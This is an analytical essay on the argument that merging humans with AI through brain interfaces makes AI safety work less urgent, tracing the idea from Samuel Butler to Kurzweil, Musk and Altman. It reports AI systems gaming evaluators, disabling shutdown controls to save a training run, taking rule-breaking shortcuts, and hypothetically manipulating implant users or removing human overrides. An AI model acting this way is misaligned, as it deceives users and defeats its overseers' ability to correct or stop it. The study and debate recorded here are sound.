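# The argument that merging with AI makes AI safety work less urgent

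## The argument and its five premises

According to the merger argument, people will join with artificial intelligence (AI) so closely that no separate AI will remain to fear, and AI safety work therefore deserves less priority than it gets. Its best-known statement comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005, p. 420), he predicted that AI would be inside human bodies and brains, and inferred that it "will reflect our values because it will be us."

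Kurzweil denied that people and advanced AI would be separate parties, as they are in the usual worry about a machine whose aims may differ from people's. If the AI is part of a person, asking whether it will turn on that person makes as little sense as asking whether the person's memory will.

Kurzweil drew a milder conclusion from this than some later advocates have. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with the danger, report that he thought AI could be catastrophic and doubted that anyone could yet guarantee its safety. He thought the best chance was to foster good values in society, because AI integrated into that society would then be more likely to share them. Elon Musk, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, went much further in a 2016 interview, quoted in the essay *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to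 get more data for AI alignment*. He said that once anyone who wants to can merge, "then we solve the control problem as well", meaning the problem of keeping a very capable AI under human control. If merging does solve it, many safety researchers are working on the wrong problem.

### The danger that merging would remove

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that the people responsible for it intend. When alignment fails, the result is goal divergence, a difference between what the system works towards and what the people it affects want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes two ways this happens. Sometimes developers give a system a goal that only roughly matches the one they have in mind. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were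 correct, without making the answers correct more often. In other cases the goal is right, but the system learns the wrong thing from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Adversarial risk is the danger that a capable AI works against people because its goals diverge from theirs. It doesn't require hostility; Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that indifference to human values, including human survival, could be enough. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Most writers define the term about as loosely.

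An AI that is indifferent to people could still get in their way. Money, computing power and access to other machines make almost any goal easier to reach, whether it is curing a disease or running a warehouse, and an AI that is switched off can't reach its goal. So an AI that plans well has a reason to gather resources and to keep people from stopping it, even though nobody designed it to do either. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same useful means.

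How much follows from this is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help agents with many different goals from the claim that such agents will pursue it. He notes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that many AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad argues that none of the leading arguments establishes it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about switching AI off. The argument has to show that agents with whole sets of goals would tend to avoid shutdown in the situations where their acts would lead to existential catastrophe, and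 this takes more assumptions than showing that an agent with a single goal tends to avoid it.

There is some direct evidence of the tendency, on a small scale. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten AI models on seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one task, a model could save a training run by disabling the controls that were about to shut it down. The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 percent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. When the researchers blocked the official route, so that only the shortcut would finish the job, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. That fits the idea that usefulness drives the behaviour. But taking these shortcuts is much less than a bid for power, and the researchers caution that the behaviour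 need not come from strategic planning against human interests.

Defenders of the merger argument don't have to take a side on whether a separate AI would gather power at people's expense. They can grant that it might, and answer that a merged AI would gather power for the person it belongs to. Someone persuaded by Thorstad has a reason to worry less whether or not people merge with AI.

Most versions of the argument rely on the brain-computer interface (BCI). Some BCIs only read, recording brain activity and passing it to a computer. In a 2021 Neuralink demonstration, a macaque played the video game Pong through an implant with 1,024 electrodes. Other BCIs also write, sending signals into the brain. Merging would require both reading and writing. It would probably also require implants, since a sensor outside the skull can't pick out single neurons. According to the essay that quotes Musk,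 merging would need breakthroughs in implant materials and surgery.

### The five premises

Kurzweil's sentence is short, and a good deal has to be true before anyone can get from it to a conclusion about AI safety work, meaning research and policy that aim to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. "Merging" names a definite state that people can reach.
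2. A merged system has the person's goals.
3. The human part keeps up with the AI part, and merging arrives in time.
4. Little danger remains from unmerged AI (systems that are not joined to any person) or from conflict among merged people.
5. AI safety work is therefore worth less than it seems.

The first premise is ambiguous because people use "merging" for very different things. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was joining the first funding round of Merge Labs, whose mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) presents brain-computer interfaces as a way for anyone to "seamlessly interact with AI". But a person can interact seamlessly with something and remain separate from it, as a good driver does with a car. "It will be us" requires a person and an AI to be so closely joined that they act as one agent. The proposals range from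 implants to copying a whole mind into a computer. The argument works only if a single proposal makes all the later premises true, so it can't rely on a better keyboard for the first premise and a fused mind for the second.

The argument depends most on its second premise. Putting an AI inside someone's skull does not by itself change what the AI works towards, because a developer still trained it on some objective. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes a hypothetical BCI containing an AI model that maximises speed or engagement. The model might learn to nudge the user's moods and choices to raise its score. Since much brain activity lies below awareness, the user might not notice, or might invent reasons for the choices afterwards. In this scenario, the AI's goals diverge from the user's even though the two are merged.

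A defender can reply that people already have conflicting drives. Nobody regards hunger as a foreign agent, and an AI part that took its aims from the person it grew up with might be no more foreign. That may be true, but getting an AI to take its aims from a person is an alignment problem. A defender who assumes this problem is already solved can't also offer merging as the reason not to work on it.

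The "human share" here means how much the person's goals influence what the merged system does. The second premise requires this share to be large at the start, and the third requires it to stay large while the AI part improves and the brain does not. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who argued that a computer could so far outstrip a brain that the hybrid would be "negligibly different" from a pure AI.

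The third premise is also about dates. Kurzweil long ago predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, according to the publisher's pages for his *The Singularity is Nearer*. If AI reaches that level years before brains can merge with it, every highly capable AI during those years will be unmerged, and merging will do nothing to reduce the danger until then.

Even a merger that went perfectly for the people who merged would leave open what happens to everyone else. In response to Kurzweil's "it will be us", the computer scientist Bill Hibbard asked, "But which of us?" In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) expected it to be the wealthy and powerful first, and the rest later if the wealthy and powerful allowed it. He added that one could make the same case for leaving nuclear weapons unregulated, since "we" build and control those too.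 Musk's condition that anyone who wants to merge can do so answers the objection about access but not the one about conflict, because people in full command of their own goals still often fight each other.

The other half of the fourth premise concerns unmerged AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy call it a "frequently forgotten point" that making some advanced AIs safe is not enough, and that any real solution has to cover most or nearly all of them. Even if everyone who merged were content, one reckless laboratory could still build a dangerous AI. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, expects much of the harm to come from interactions and feedback loops in mixed societies of humans and machines, and not only from individual misaligned systems. On that view, things could go badly even if no merged person had any inner conflict. Großmann also doubts that people have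 a stable, identifiable set of values for an AI to match. He is criticizing alignment research, but the objection applies equally to the phrase "our values" in Kurzweil's sentence.

The fifth premise is the argument's conclusion, but it belongs on the list because it adds two assumptions. One is that people can reach a safe merger without the safety work they would neglect if they accepted the argument. The other is that this work has little use once adversarial risk is gone.

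### Needless, postponable or a worse buy

"Worth less than it seems" could mean that safety work is unnecessary, that it can wait, or that the money spent on it would do more good if spent on brain interfaces. These conclusions don't all need the same support.

Anyone who calls safety work needless needs all five premises, and needs them to be close to certain. A little arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the probability that the first four premises all hold. Let *V* be the value of safety work if at least one of them fails, and *v* its value if they all hold. The expected value of safety work is then

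(1 − *p*)*V* + *pv*.

If safety work does no harm in a merged world, its expected value is at least (1 − *p*)*V*, where *p* is the probability that all four premises hold and *V* is the value the work would have if merging were out of the question. Suppose someone quite sympathetic to the argument gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it. The chance that all four hold is then about 41 percent, so safety work keeps at least 59 percent of *V*. At 95 percent for each premise, it still keeps at least about 19 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but they suggest that someone who believes in merging can reasonably consider safety work less valuable, though they will find it very hard to justify dropping it.

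People who say that safety work can wait need to assume less in one respect. They can accept that unmerged AI will be dangerous some day, as long as merged people, cleverer than anyone now alive, will be there to deal with it. They still need the first two premises in full, since these merged people must exist and must still have human goals, but they need only part of the fourth, a calm interval before the merged people arrive. Their argument then depends almost entirely on the timing in the third premise. Older arguments for waiting assumed that advanced AI was far off. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that nobody knows how much progress safe AI requires, or in which fields, so it is reasonable to begin early. The merger argument is more vulnerable to this reply because it needs merging to come before dangerous AI does, and each advance in AI that brain interfaces fail to match makes this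 less likely.

The claim about money compares two uses of funds, so it can hold even if the premises are quite uncertain. It needs the first four premises to be likely enough to make merging worth a bet. It also depends on an unlisted premise, that extra spending would bring a good merger closer and would lower the risk by more than the same sum spent on safety work. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) treats two-way interfaces as a countermeasure to advancing AI, and favors devices that add to the brain over ones that replace parts of it, because the skull limits how far a replacement can grow. That is a reason to choose one kind of device over the other, but it leaves open whether either is a better use of money than safety research.

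A simpler case for funding BCIs needs neither of the first two premises. Recordings of brain activity might help developers train or check a separate AI by providing more and better data on what people think and value. The essay that quotes Musk explores this use and suggests that the non-invasive devices already on sale might be enough. But a donor who funds BCIs for this reason is supporting AI safety work.

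## Who has made the argument, from Samuel Butler to Sam Altman

The merger argument is older than computers. In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, warned in print that machines would take over from people. Two years later he answered his own warning by arguing that machines were already part of people. His examples included umbrellas and railway trains, which later writers replaced with brain surgery, uploading and implants. These writers have disagreed about what the danger is, and surprisingly few have concluded that anyone should do less about it.

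### Butler answers himself

Samuel Butler was a farmer who later became a well-known novelist. In *Canterbury Pieces*, a collection of his writing for a Christchurch newspaper, he began by treating machines as a new form of life. His 1863 letter "Darwin among the Machines" pointed out that they were developing much faster than any animal or plant. People kept giving them more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler said would one day be to machines what intellect is to people. By then, he wrote, man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

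Butler expected the machines to look after people as farmers look after cattle, because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. He still called for "war to the death" against the machines. If people couldn't give machines up, he added, this would prove that their servitude had begun.

In 1865, back in England, Butler sent the same newspaper a reply called "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-thoughts"). He now wrote that it was a mistake to treat machines as beings with identities of their own, because they are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. He described an umbrella as an organ for wet weather and a train as a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people can own at once, and said a man's memory "goes in a pocket-book". On this view machines can never triumph over mankind, since each new one is an addition to the human body.

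In his reply, Butler made the merger argument about steam engines rather than AI. He stopped treating machines as rivals by counting them as part of the person, which required no change to the machines themselves. This works well for an umbrella, which has no aims that could conflict with its owner's, but less well for the self-regulating machines that had worried him in 1863. He didn't discuss those in his reply.

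Butler did see that the rich would gain more than the poor. If machines are limbs, the rich have more of them, and he wrote that the main varieties of the human race now lay "among the rich and the poor". He called the Rothschilds the most astonishing organisms the world had yet seen. He was at least half joking, but 140 years later Hibbard asked "which of us?" and raised much the same objection to Kurzweil.

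In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler gave the two views to rival writers in an imaginary country. The writer who opposes machines takes his rival's best point, that machines become part of the people who use them, and uses it against him. An astronomer can see the mountains of the moon only by making the telescope part of himself, he argues, and this makes him dependent on it. He is also impatient with people who call the danger too remote to worry about. He wins the debate, and the people destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years.

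The losing writer, who defends machines as limbs, fears that they might do so much for people that the body would waste away, leaving a mind attached to machinery. This is an early form of the worry about the human share, although Butler's character sees the body as the part at risk and assumes the mind would stay in charge. Butler himself took the limb view more seriously than the detail about whisky suggests. He wrote in a preface to the novel that this view had led him to the theory in his later book *Life and Habit*.

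### Bernal and Licklider: merging without a rival

The British physicist J. D. Bernal wrote in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) that clothes and spectacles already belonged to the "effective human body", and that the decisive step would come when surgeons put foreign parts into living tissue. He offered a fable in which a person spends sixty to a hundred and twenty years in an ordinary body, dancing and making love. Surgeons then move the person's brain into a rigid cylinder, where an artificial heart and lungs supply it with blood, and connect its nerves to telescopes, microphones, radio equipment and mechanical limbs.

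Bernal expected this to extend beyond one brain, because anyone who can connect a nerve to an electrical device can also connect it to a cell in somebody else's brain, by wire or radio. Joined minds would work together for long stretches and finally live as one, and the compound mind would outlast any of its members. In time synthetic parts would replace the brain cells themselves, and he thought this would happen without any break in consciousness.

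Hostile machines hardly figure in the book. Bernal expected people to make artificial life, but to keep it "ancillary to human activity" and not let it evolve freely outside experiments, and he said no more about it. He worried more that humanity might split in two. He gave his scheme, or something like it, about an even chance, and imagined that scientists and people who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, would alter themselves while the rest stayed as they were. If there wasn't room for both, the altered people would reduce the others' numbers until they were no longer an inconvenience. Or, more kindly, the altered people might leave for space and keep the earth as a "human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants never noticed.

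He thought the scientists' attachment to the rest of humanity stood in the way of such a split, but he expected it to weaken with time. So the oldest detailed account of merging contains a catastrophe in which the danger comes from the people who merged first rather than from an AI that has gone wrong.

Bernal also thought a merged mind might come into conflict with itself. The human mind evolved together with the body, so altering the body would alter the mind in ways nobody could predict. He expected people to go ahead regardless, and allowed that the results might "wreck the whole organism". Linked minds might grow into a single intelligence, or into several that developed apart and came into conflict. He thought the second was more likely because of the distances of space. He didn't think greater wisdom would make any of this safer, because people who know more also take greater risks.

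The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider introduced the word "symbiosis" to the discussion in 1960 with his paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. Licklider, who was not afraid of machines, wanted computers to help people think through problems they had not yet formulated. People and computers would work in "very close coupling", without surgery. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work.

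A partnership like that has human goals because Licklider defined it that way. He could do this because the computers of 1960 did what their programs specified, and none had learned its goals from training. He therefore didn't face the hard part of the merger argument's second premise, which is getting the machine's half to pursue the person's goals.

Licklider also doubted that the arrangement would last. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* he called it "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions. He guessed that people and computers would work together for fifteen years before then, though he allowed that it might be ten or five hundred, and he expected that period to be the most exciting in the history of human thought. So the first person to make a serious case for human-computer symbiosis saw it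 as a stage on the way to machines that could work without people, whereas some people now use his word for a permanent defence against AI.

### Keeping up with the machines

By the late 1980s, writers on merging were addressing the danger that Licklider had set aside. They argued that if machines were going to think better than people, people had to become more like machines or fall behind.

Hans Moravec, an American roboticist and the author of *Mind Children* (1988), proposed mind uploading, which means copying the information in a human brain into a computer so that the mind can run there. Sotala and Yampolskiy present this as a plan for keeping up with AI, but report that Moravec had grave doubts about it. He expected uploading to arrive after human-level AI. He also thought that uploaded minds would be weaker than minds native to computers, because human minds evolved for a very different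 environment, and that they could catch up only by becoming radically non-human. The merger argument requires people to stay competitive and keep their human goals, but Moravec thought that staying competitive would probably mean losing much of what made them human.

Moravec didn't rely on uploading for safety, either. He expected efficient robots to squeeze people out of existence if governments did nothing, and recommended taxes to support the human population. He also wanted laws requiring AI systems to be programmed to be safe and subservient to human desires, which would now be called AI safety regulation. Citing him in favour of merging without mentioning these laws leaves out part of his view.

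The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted in *The coming technological Singularity* that greater-than-human intelligence would appear within thirty years. He thought it could come from building an AI, or from linking people and computers so intimately that the users might "reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". Vinge called the second approach intelligence amplification. He thought it might well be easier than building an AI, and he wanted more research on it.

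But Vinge wasn't sure that merging was the safer route. He suggested that, because evolution has left people with a deadly competitive streak, a mind built from scratch might turn out gentler than one with a human core. This counts against the view that merging makes AI safe by giving it human goals, since Vinge saw those goals as part of the problem. He also doubted that a separate AI could be kept confined, though, so he wasn't recommending building one instead.

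In 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking made the case for merging with AI in the form that Silicon Valley later adopted. He told the German magazine *Focus* that computers were improving so much faster than people that they might develop intelligence and take over the world. He therefore called for the rapid development of technology to connect brains directly to computers, so that artificial brains would add to human intelligence rather than oppose it. But he didn't infer that other precautions had become less urgent, and in 2015 he signed an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI beneficial.

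In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that robots would not take over from people, because people would already have built the same technology into their own bodies and would stay a step ahead of any pure robot. Of the writers discussed so far, only Butler in 1865 was as reassuring. A reader could fairly take Brooks to imply that work on controlling robots is unnecessary. But he also had a reason for calm that didn't depend on merging. In 2014 he wrote that AI is a tool, not a threat, on the grounds that malevolent AI was extremely far off, so he might dismiss the urgency of safety work even if nobody merged with AI.

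### Kurzweil's alarm and reassurance

Critics have found it easy to read Kurzweil as saying that merging solves every problem, and a 2017 interview shows why. In the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, the moderator had just proposed discussing regulation when Kurzweil interrupted. "This is not an alien invasion of intelligent machines from Mars," he said. People make tools to extend their reach, he argued, and they were going to "literally merge" with AI to become smarter. He thought it arbitrary whether a device sits inside or outside the body, since a smartphone is already a brain extender, and Butler had made the same point about the pocket-book.

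Kurzweil still saw a need for regulation. He went on to describe powerful new technologies as an existential risk, and recommended the approach that biologists took in the 1970s, when they met at Asilomar in California and drew up guidelines for the safe use of biotechnology. Many such guidelines had since become law, which Kurzweil called "the goal". He welcomed the first conference at Asilomar on the ethics of AI, but opposed banning AI or slowing it down.

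His evidence for the Asilomar model was weaker than he made it sound. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that abuse of biotechnology, accidental or deliberate, had so far harmed nobody. But Jesse Gelsinger, an eighteen-year-old American, died in a gene-therapy trial in 1999, and investigators found serious failings in how the researchers had run it. Still, he overrated what guidelines had achieved, so he can hardly have thought them pointless.

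His position in 2005 had been similar, though gloomier. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he generally supported regulation, research into defences against dangerous technologies, and giving up some of those technologies. He put his hope in AI's integration into a society with good values only because he feared that these measures might not be enough for AI.

Kurzweil reasoned in the opposite order from an advocate of the merger argument, who starts from merging and infers that safety work is less urgent. He began with doubts about whether safety work could succeed, and merging was the option he had left. His doubts were also about whether anyone could guarantee safe AI, and someone who shares them may still think it well worth halving the risk, just as airlines inspect their engines even though nobody can guarantee a safe flight.

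By the time he published *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024, Ray Kurzweil was giving a different reason to merge. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* quotes a passage in which he called merging with superintelligent AI "a means to a higher end". In his view, once people have backed up their brains on digital hardware, their behaviour can match their values and failing bodies will no longer cut their lives short. He expected people to have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. These promises of longer and better lives would appeal to somebody who had never worried about hostile AI.

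The link between the book and fear of AI comes from the New Republic's reviewer, who describes Kurzweil's career as an attempt to correct the picture of AI as an external threat. That picture owes much to HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This seems a fair description of Kurzweil's message, but it doesn't imply that he thinks the threat is imaginary, and the reviewer grants that he is "alive to existential risks". The reviewer's sharper complaint is that Kurzweil worries too little about what wealthy states and individuals might do with such machines. Merging wouldn't answer that complaint, since those states and individuals could merge too.

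### Musk and Altman

Elon Musk, unlike Kurzweil, said that merging would "solve the control problem". Sam Altman was interviewing him in 2016 for Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups, of which Altman was then president. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* quotes a longer passage that includes Musk's reasoning. He began by observing that people already have a digital extension of themselves, but that bandwidth, the rate at which information can pass between the extension and the brain, limits it. A wider connection, he argued, would make a person an "AI-human symbiote". If everyone who wants this can have it, he said, there is no need to fear "some evil dictator AI", because "we are the AI collectively".

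That last step relies on two separate ideas. The first is Butler's idea that a part of me can't be my enemy. The second is that no single AI can become a dictator if millions of people each have a powerful AI of their own, which doesn't require implants. OpenAI's founders had said much the same as this second idea in December 2015, when they announced the company with Musk and Altman as its co-chairs. They wanted AI to extend the wills of individual people and to be available to as many people as possible, and they planned to do this with ordinary software.

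Spreading AI widely protects people from a dictator only if each AI does what its owner wants. If millions of systems share a flaw in their training, owning one of them is no defence. Getting a capable AI to do what its owner wants is the control problem, so Musk's second idea assumes a solution to the problem that merging was supposed to solve. The first idea has the same gap unless a fast connection somehow gives the AI the goals of the person connected to it. In June 2016, a few months before the interview, Musk had compared the AI to a third layer of the brain, on top of the cortex and the limbic system (the older part that deals with emotion), which suggests he expected it to fit in as those two do.

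Musk's actions don't suggest that he thought other safety work was a waste. In 2015 he gave ten million dollars for research on keeping AI beneficial, and in 2023, seven years after he co-founded Neuralink, he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models. Perhaps he regarded merging as the best outcome and, sensibly, wanted other safety work done in case it came late. If so, people who quote the interview to argue that merging makes safety work less urgent may find less support in it than they want.

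A year after the interview, Altman set out his own version in *The Merge* (2017). He argued that people will build superhuman AI unless they destroy themselves first. Humans and AI will then be two species that both want to be dominant, and because only one can be, they "are going to have conflict". He thought it would be better to have "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he thought, humanity would serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like a small program that starts a larger one and then has nothing left to do.

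Altman's argument relies heavily on the word "species", and he took for granted that AI would want dominance. Animal species compete for food and territory because evolution has shaped them to survive and breed, but an AI gets its aims from training. It might still seek dominance as a means to some other goal. This is the instrumental convergence argument, which Thorstad and others dispute.

His remedy also has a gap. "One team" describes a good outcome, but Altman gave no reason to think that joining a person to an AI would produce it. He defined merging broadly, and wrote that people might plug electrodes into their brains or "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". Friends are still separate people, and if conflict between them is unlikely, that is because they care about each other. A chatbot that cares about people is an aligned AI. An AI connected to someone's brain by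 electrodes would also have to be made to care about that person.

He thought the merge had already begun, but in his examples of it, people aren't setting the goals. He wrote that phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. He admitted that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms wanted him to do, and that he had been addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop.

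Altman seems to have come round to the same view. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, called social media feeds "an example of misaligned AI" because they exploit short-term preferences at the expense of what people want in the long run. He didn't mention that he had cited the same feeds in an earlier essay as evidence that the merge was under way, though the two essays together imply that it began with a misaligned AI.

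Altman's two essays are closer to each other on the urgency of safety than either is to the merger argument. He ends the first by calling for the whole world to take the subject much more seriously and to start coordinating, since coordination takes time. In the second, he writes that "the merge happens slowly", that fast brain interfaces may arrive within a decade, and that some people will probably "plug in" while many live much as they do now. His first step there is to solve the alignment problem, and his second is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He therefore puts control before wide access, whereas Musk, in his interview, expected wide access to take care of control. Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, so he is evidently still interested in merging, but he didn't list it among the steps that make AI safe.

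### Who draws the conclusion

Of these writers, Musk comes closest to saying outright that merging makes safety work less urgent. He said that merging solves the control problem. If he is right, other work on that problem is at best a backup, but he didn't draw that conclusion himself and went on supporting such work. Butler, in a comic essay of 1865, and Brooks, in a book about robots that he didn't expect to be dangerous anyway, both imply that there is little to guard against.

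Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on uploading, went further on the practical question. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he criticized plans to create safe AI and considered uploading both more feasible and more reliable. His claim about where effort is better spent is more useful than Musk's to someone deciding what to fund. Koene could make it while taking the danger from AI entirely seriously, and judging it requires comparing the prospects of two research programmes.

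Others mostly attribute to Kurzweil the conclusion that merging with AI makes safety work less urgent. Hibbard's comparison with nuclear weapons exposed a weakness in his claim that "it will be us", but Kurzweil was not arguing for leaving AI alone. Altman is often named alongside Musk as an advocate of merging, and he is one, but he asks for alignment first.

Specialists in AI risk have generally treated merging as a way of dealing with the danger. In 2015 Sotala and Yampolskiy listed the beliefs that could justify ignoring the risk: that advanced AI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that little useful work is possible yet, or that it wouldn't matter if AI destroyed humanity. They did not include the belief that humans will merge with AI. They counted merging among the most promising medium-term proposals, alongside regulation and methods of confining AI, and for the long term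 they recommended research on getting AI to learn human values. But according to *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, merging is quite unpopular as a strategy among AI safety researchers, and it isn't entirely clear what its advocates are proposing.

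## What merging with AI could mean

Advocates of merging with AI have said little about what merging is, and without knowing that, nobody can judge whether it is possible. For *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), the pseudonymous writer niplav searched the internet and asked two online communities that discuss AI alignment for an explanation of how merging would work and why it would make AI safer, but found nothing adequate. The fullest account, a very long 2017 article about Neuralink by the blogger Tim Urban, didn't make clear how the merging was supposed to happen. niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, thought it worrying that Neuralink's founders had built a company on a "vision that has no clearly articulated path to success".

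*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) is more exact than Musk's and Altman's earlier accounts, at least about ordinary software. It sets out three conditions for an AI system to become part of how someone thinks: the person and the system adapt to each other, the system does the same job as the mental function it takes over, and each directly affects what the other does. The paper also lists predictions that could prove it wrong, which Musk and Altman did not. But none of the three conditions mentions goals, so a scheduling assistant could apparently meet them all while steering its user towards restaurants that pay its developer. Someone might answer that such an assistant isn't doing the same job as the user's own judgement. But then the second condition already requires the assistant to serve the user's goals, and nobody can tell whether a person has merged with an AI until someone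 has checked the AI's alignment.

### Enhancement, merging and alignment aid

In *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, the philosopher Robert Long distinguished merging from two other uses of BCIs that are easy to confuse with it, a division he took from an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg.

Enhancement makes a person more capable, for instance by adding a new sense. Long cites an experiment in which researchers gave rats an implant that let them detect infrared light. The implant gave the rats new information but had no aims that could conflict with theirs.

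Alignment aid means using brain recordings to train or check a separate AI. People who rate an AI's answers often give only a yes or a no, and developers might learn more from a recording of how their brains reacted. Developers might also train a model to imitate a person's brain activity along with their words, hoping it would think about the words more as a person does. These ideas are very sketchy, according to Long.

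Merging is supposed to go further than enhancing people or helping with alignment, by joining the person to the AI. Only merging could support the merger argument, because enhanced people still face a separate AI, though they may be better at dealing with it, and helping with alignment is a kind of AI safety work. The same implant might serve all three purposes, so a better implant doesn't by itself bring merging closer.

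Merging is hard to describe without describing something else. The method niplav considers most straightforward is to make a person with an implant part of the AI's reward function, the rule that scores how well the AI is doing. The AI would present possible outcomes, the person would signal how desirable each one was, and the AI would look for ways to reach the best. Under Long's division, this is alignment aid, because the AI still does all the planning and acting while the person gives it better feedback.

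### From chatbots to uploads

People have used "merging" for at least five arrangements. The table lists them from loosest to tightest, and its three questions are relevant to the later premises of the merger argument.

| Version | Who sets the machine's goals? | Who can disconnect it? | Could the machine act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily reliance on a chatbot | The developer, and the user within the developer's limits | The user or the provider | Yes |
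| A faster interface | The developer and the user, as with a chatbot | The user or the provider, perhaps with a surgeon's help | Yes |
| Control shared between brain and software | Partly the person, depending on which decisions they keep | The person, unless the software can prevent it | Probably, unless its designers make it depend on the person |
| An artificial extension built like brain tissue | Perhaps the person, if it learns its aims from their brain | Probably a surgeon, at some cost to the person | Perhaps not |
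| Uploading | The person, if the copy is accurate | Whoever runs the computer | No separate machine remains |

Altman counted close friendship with a chatbot as a merge. But he also wrote that the algorithms already steering people "optimize for what their creators tell them to optimize for", so by his own account the developers set the goals. Developers can also cut the connection. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that when someone reasons with the help of an AI system, restricting the system restricts the conditions under which that person thinks, so whoever disrupts it owes a justification proportionate to what they cut off. That seems right, but it also shows how much power the provider keeps. When the user logs off, the same model goes on working for millions of other people, so this kind of merging, though it certainly exists, leaves the AI as separate as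 it was before.

A faster interface changes less than it appears to. niplav argues that a person at a keyboard can already supervise an AI in almost every way that a person with an implant could, such as by giving feedback or inspecting its workings, and that the implant only makes this quicker. If it doubles a person's speed and the AI then becomes twice as capable, the advantage is gone. niplav may underrate what an implant could pick up. One reader of Long's essay pointed out that people can't report their reactions on fifteen scales at once, though the reactions are there in the brain. But picking up those reactions would also just improve the feedback to an AI that remains separate from the person.

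Shared control gives the person a real part in what the system does. In one of niplav's examples, engineers remove the part of an AI that makes long-term plans, where dangerous aims seem most likely to do harm. A person with a BCI does that planning instead, and the software handles only the short term. In another, the person can override whatever the software is about to do. An AI whose goals differ from the person's would have a reason to remove the override, so the arrangement looks stable only if the AI's goals are already acceptable.

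Musk imagines something closer to an extension of the brain. In the passage niplav quotes, Urban explains that a person whose AI solved a problem would say "I got it" rather than "My AI got it". But the extension could feel like part of its owner and still work towards different aims. A better candidate for merging would be artificial tissue that starts with no aims, learns alongside one brain and is useless outside it. Present implants reach only a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons and are far from this.

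In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes three ways to upload a mind. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, record it layer by layer and build a computer model from the records. Gradual uploading uses tiny devices that each attach to a neuron, learn to imitate it and then take its place. Nondestructive uploading would require a scanner that could record a living brain in full detail, and Chalmers did not expect one soon.

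An accurate upload would start with the person's goals, because it would work the same way as the person's brain. But it would be a human mind on new hardware, with no AI joined to it, and it may still have to deal with AI systems that developers trained separately. On Long's division, uploading looks more like an extreme enhancement than a merge. Something similar is true of the artificial brain tissue, since the more closely an extension resembles the brain, the less it resembles the AI systems people fear.

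The first premise is true of chatbots, but merging with a chatbot isn't enough for Musk's argument. His argument requires a powerful AI, trained for other purposes, to become part of a person and take on that person's goals. The kinds of merger most likely to preserve a person's goals include little or none of the AI that was supposed to be dangerous. Shared control comes closest to what the argument requires, but it works only if someone has already made the AI willing to share control.

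### Otto's notebook and the AI assistant

Kurzweil called the smartphone a brain extender, and Musk said that people already have a digital extension of themselves. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a serious argument for something like this in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*. They imagined two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, and that his belief was in the notebook, because the notebook plays the part in his life that memory plays in Inga's.

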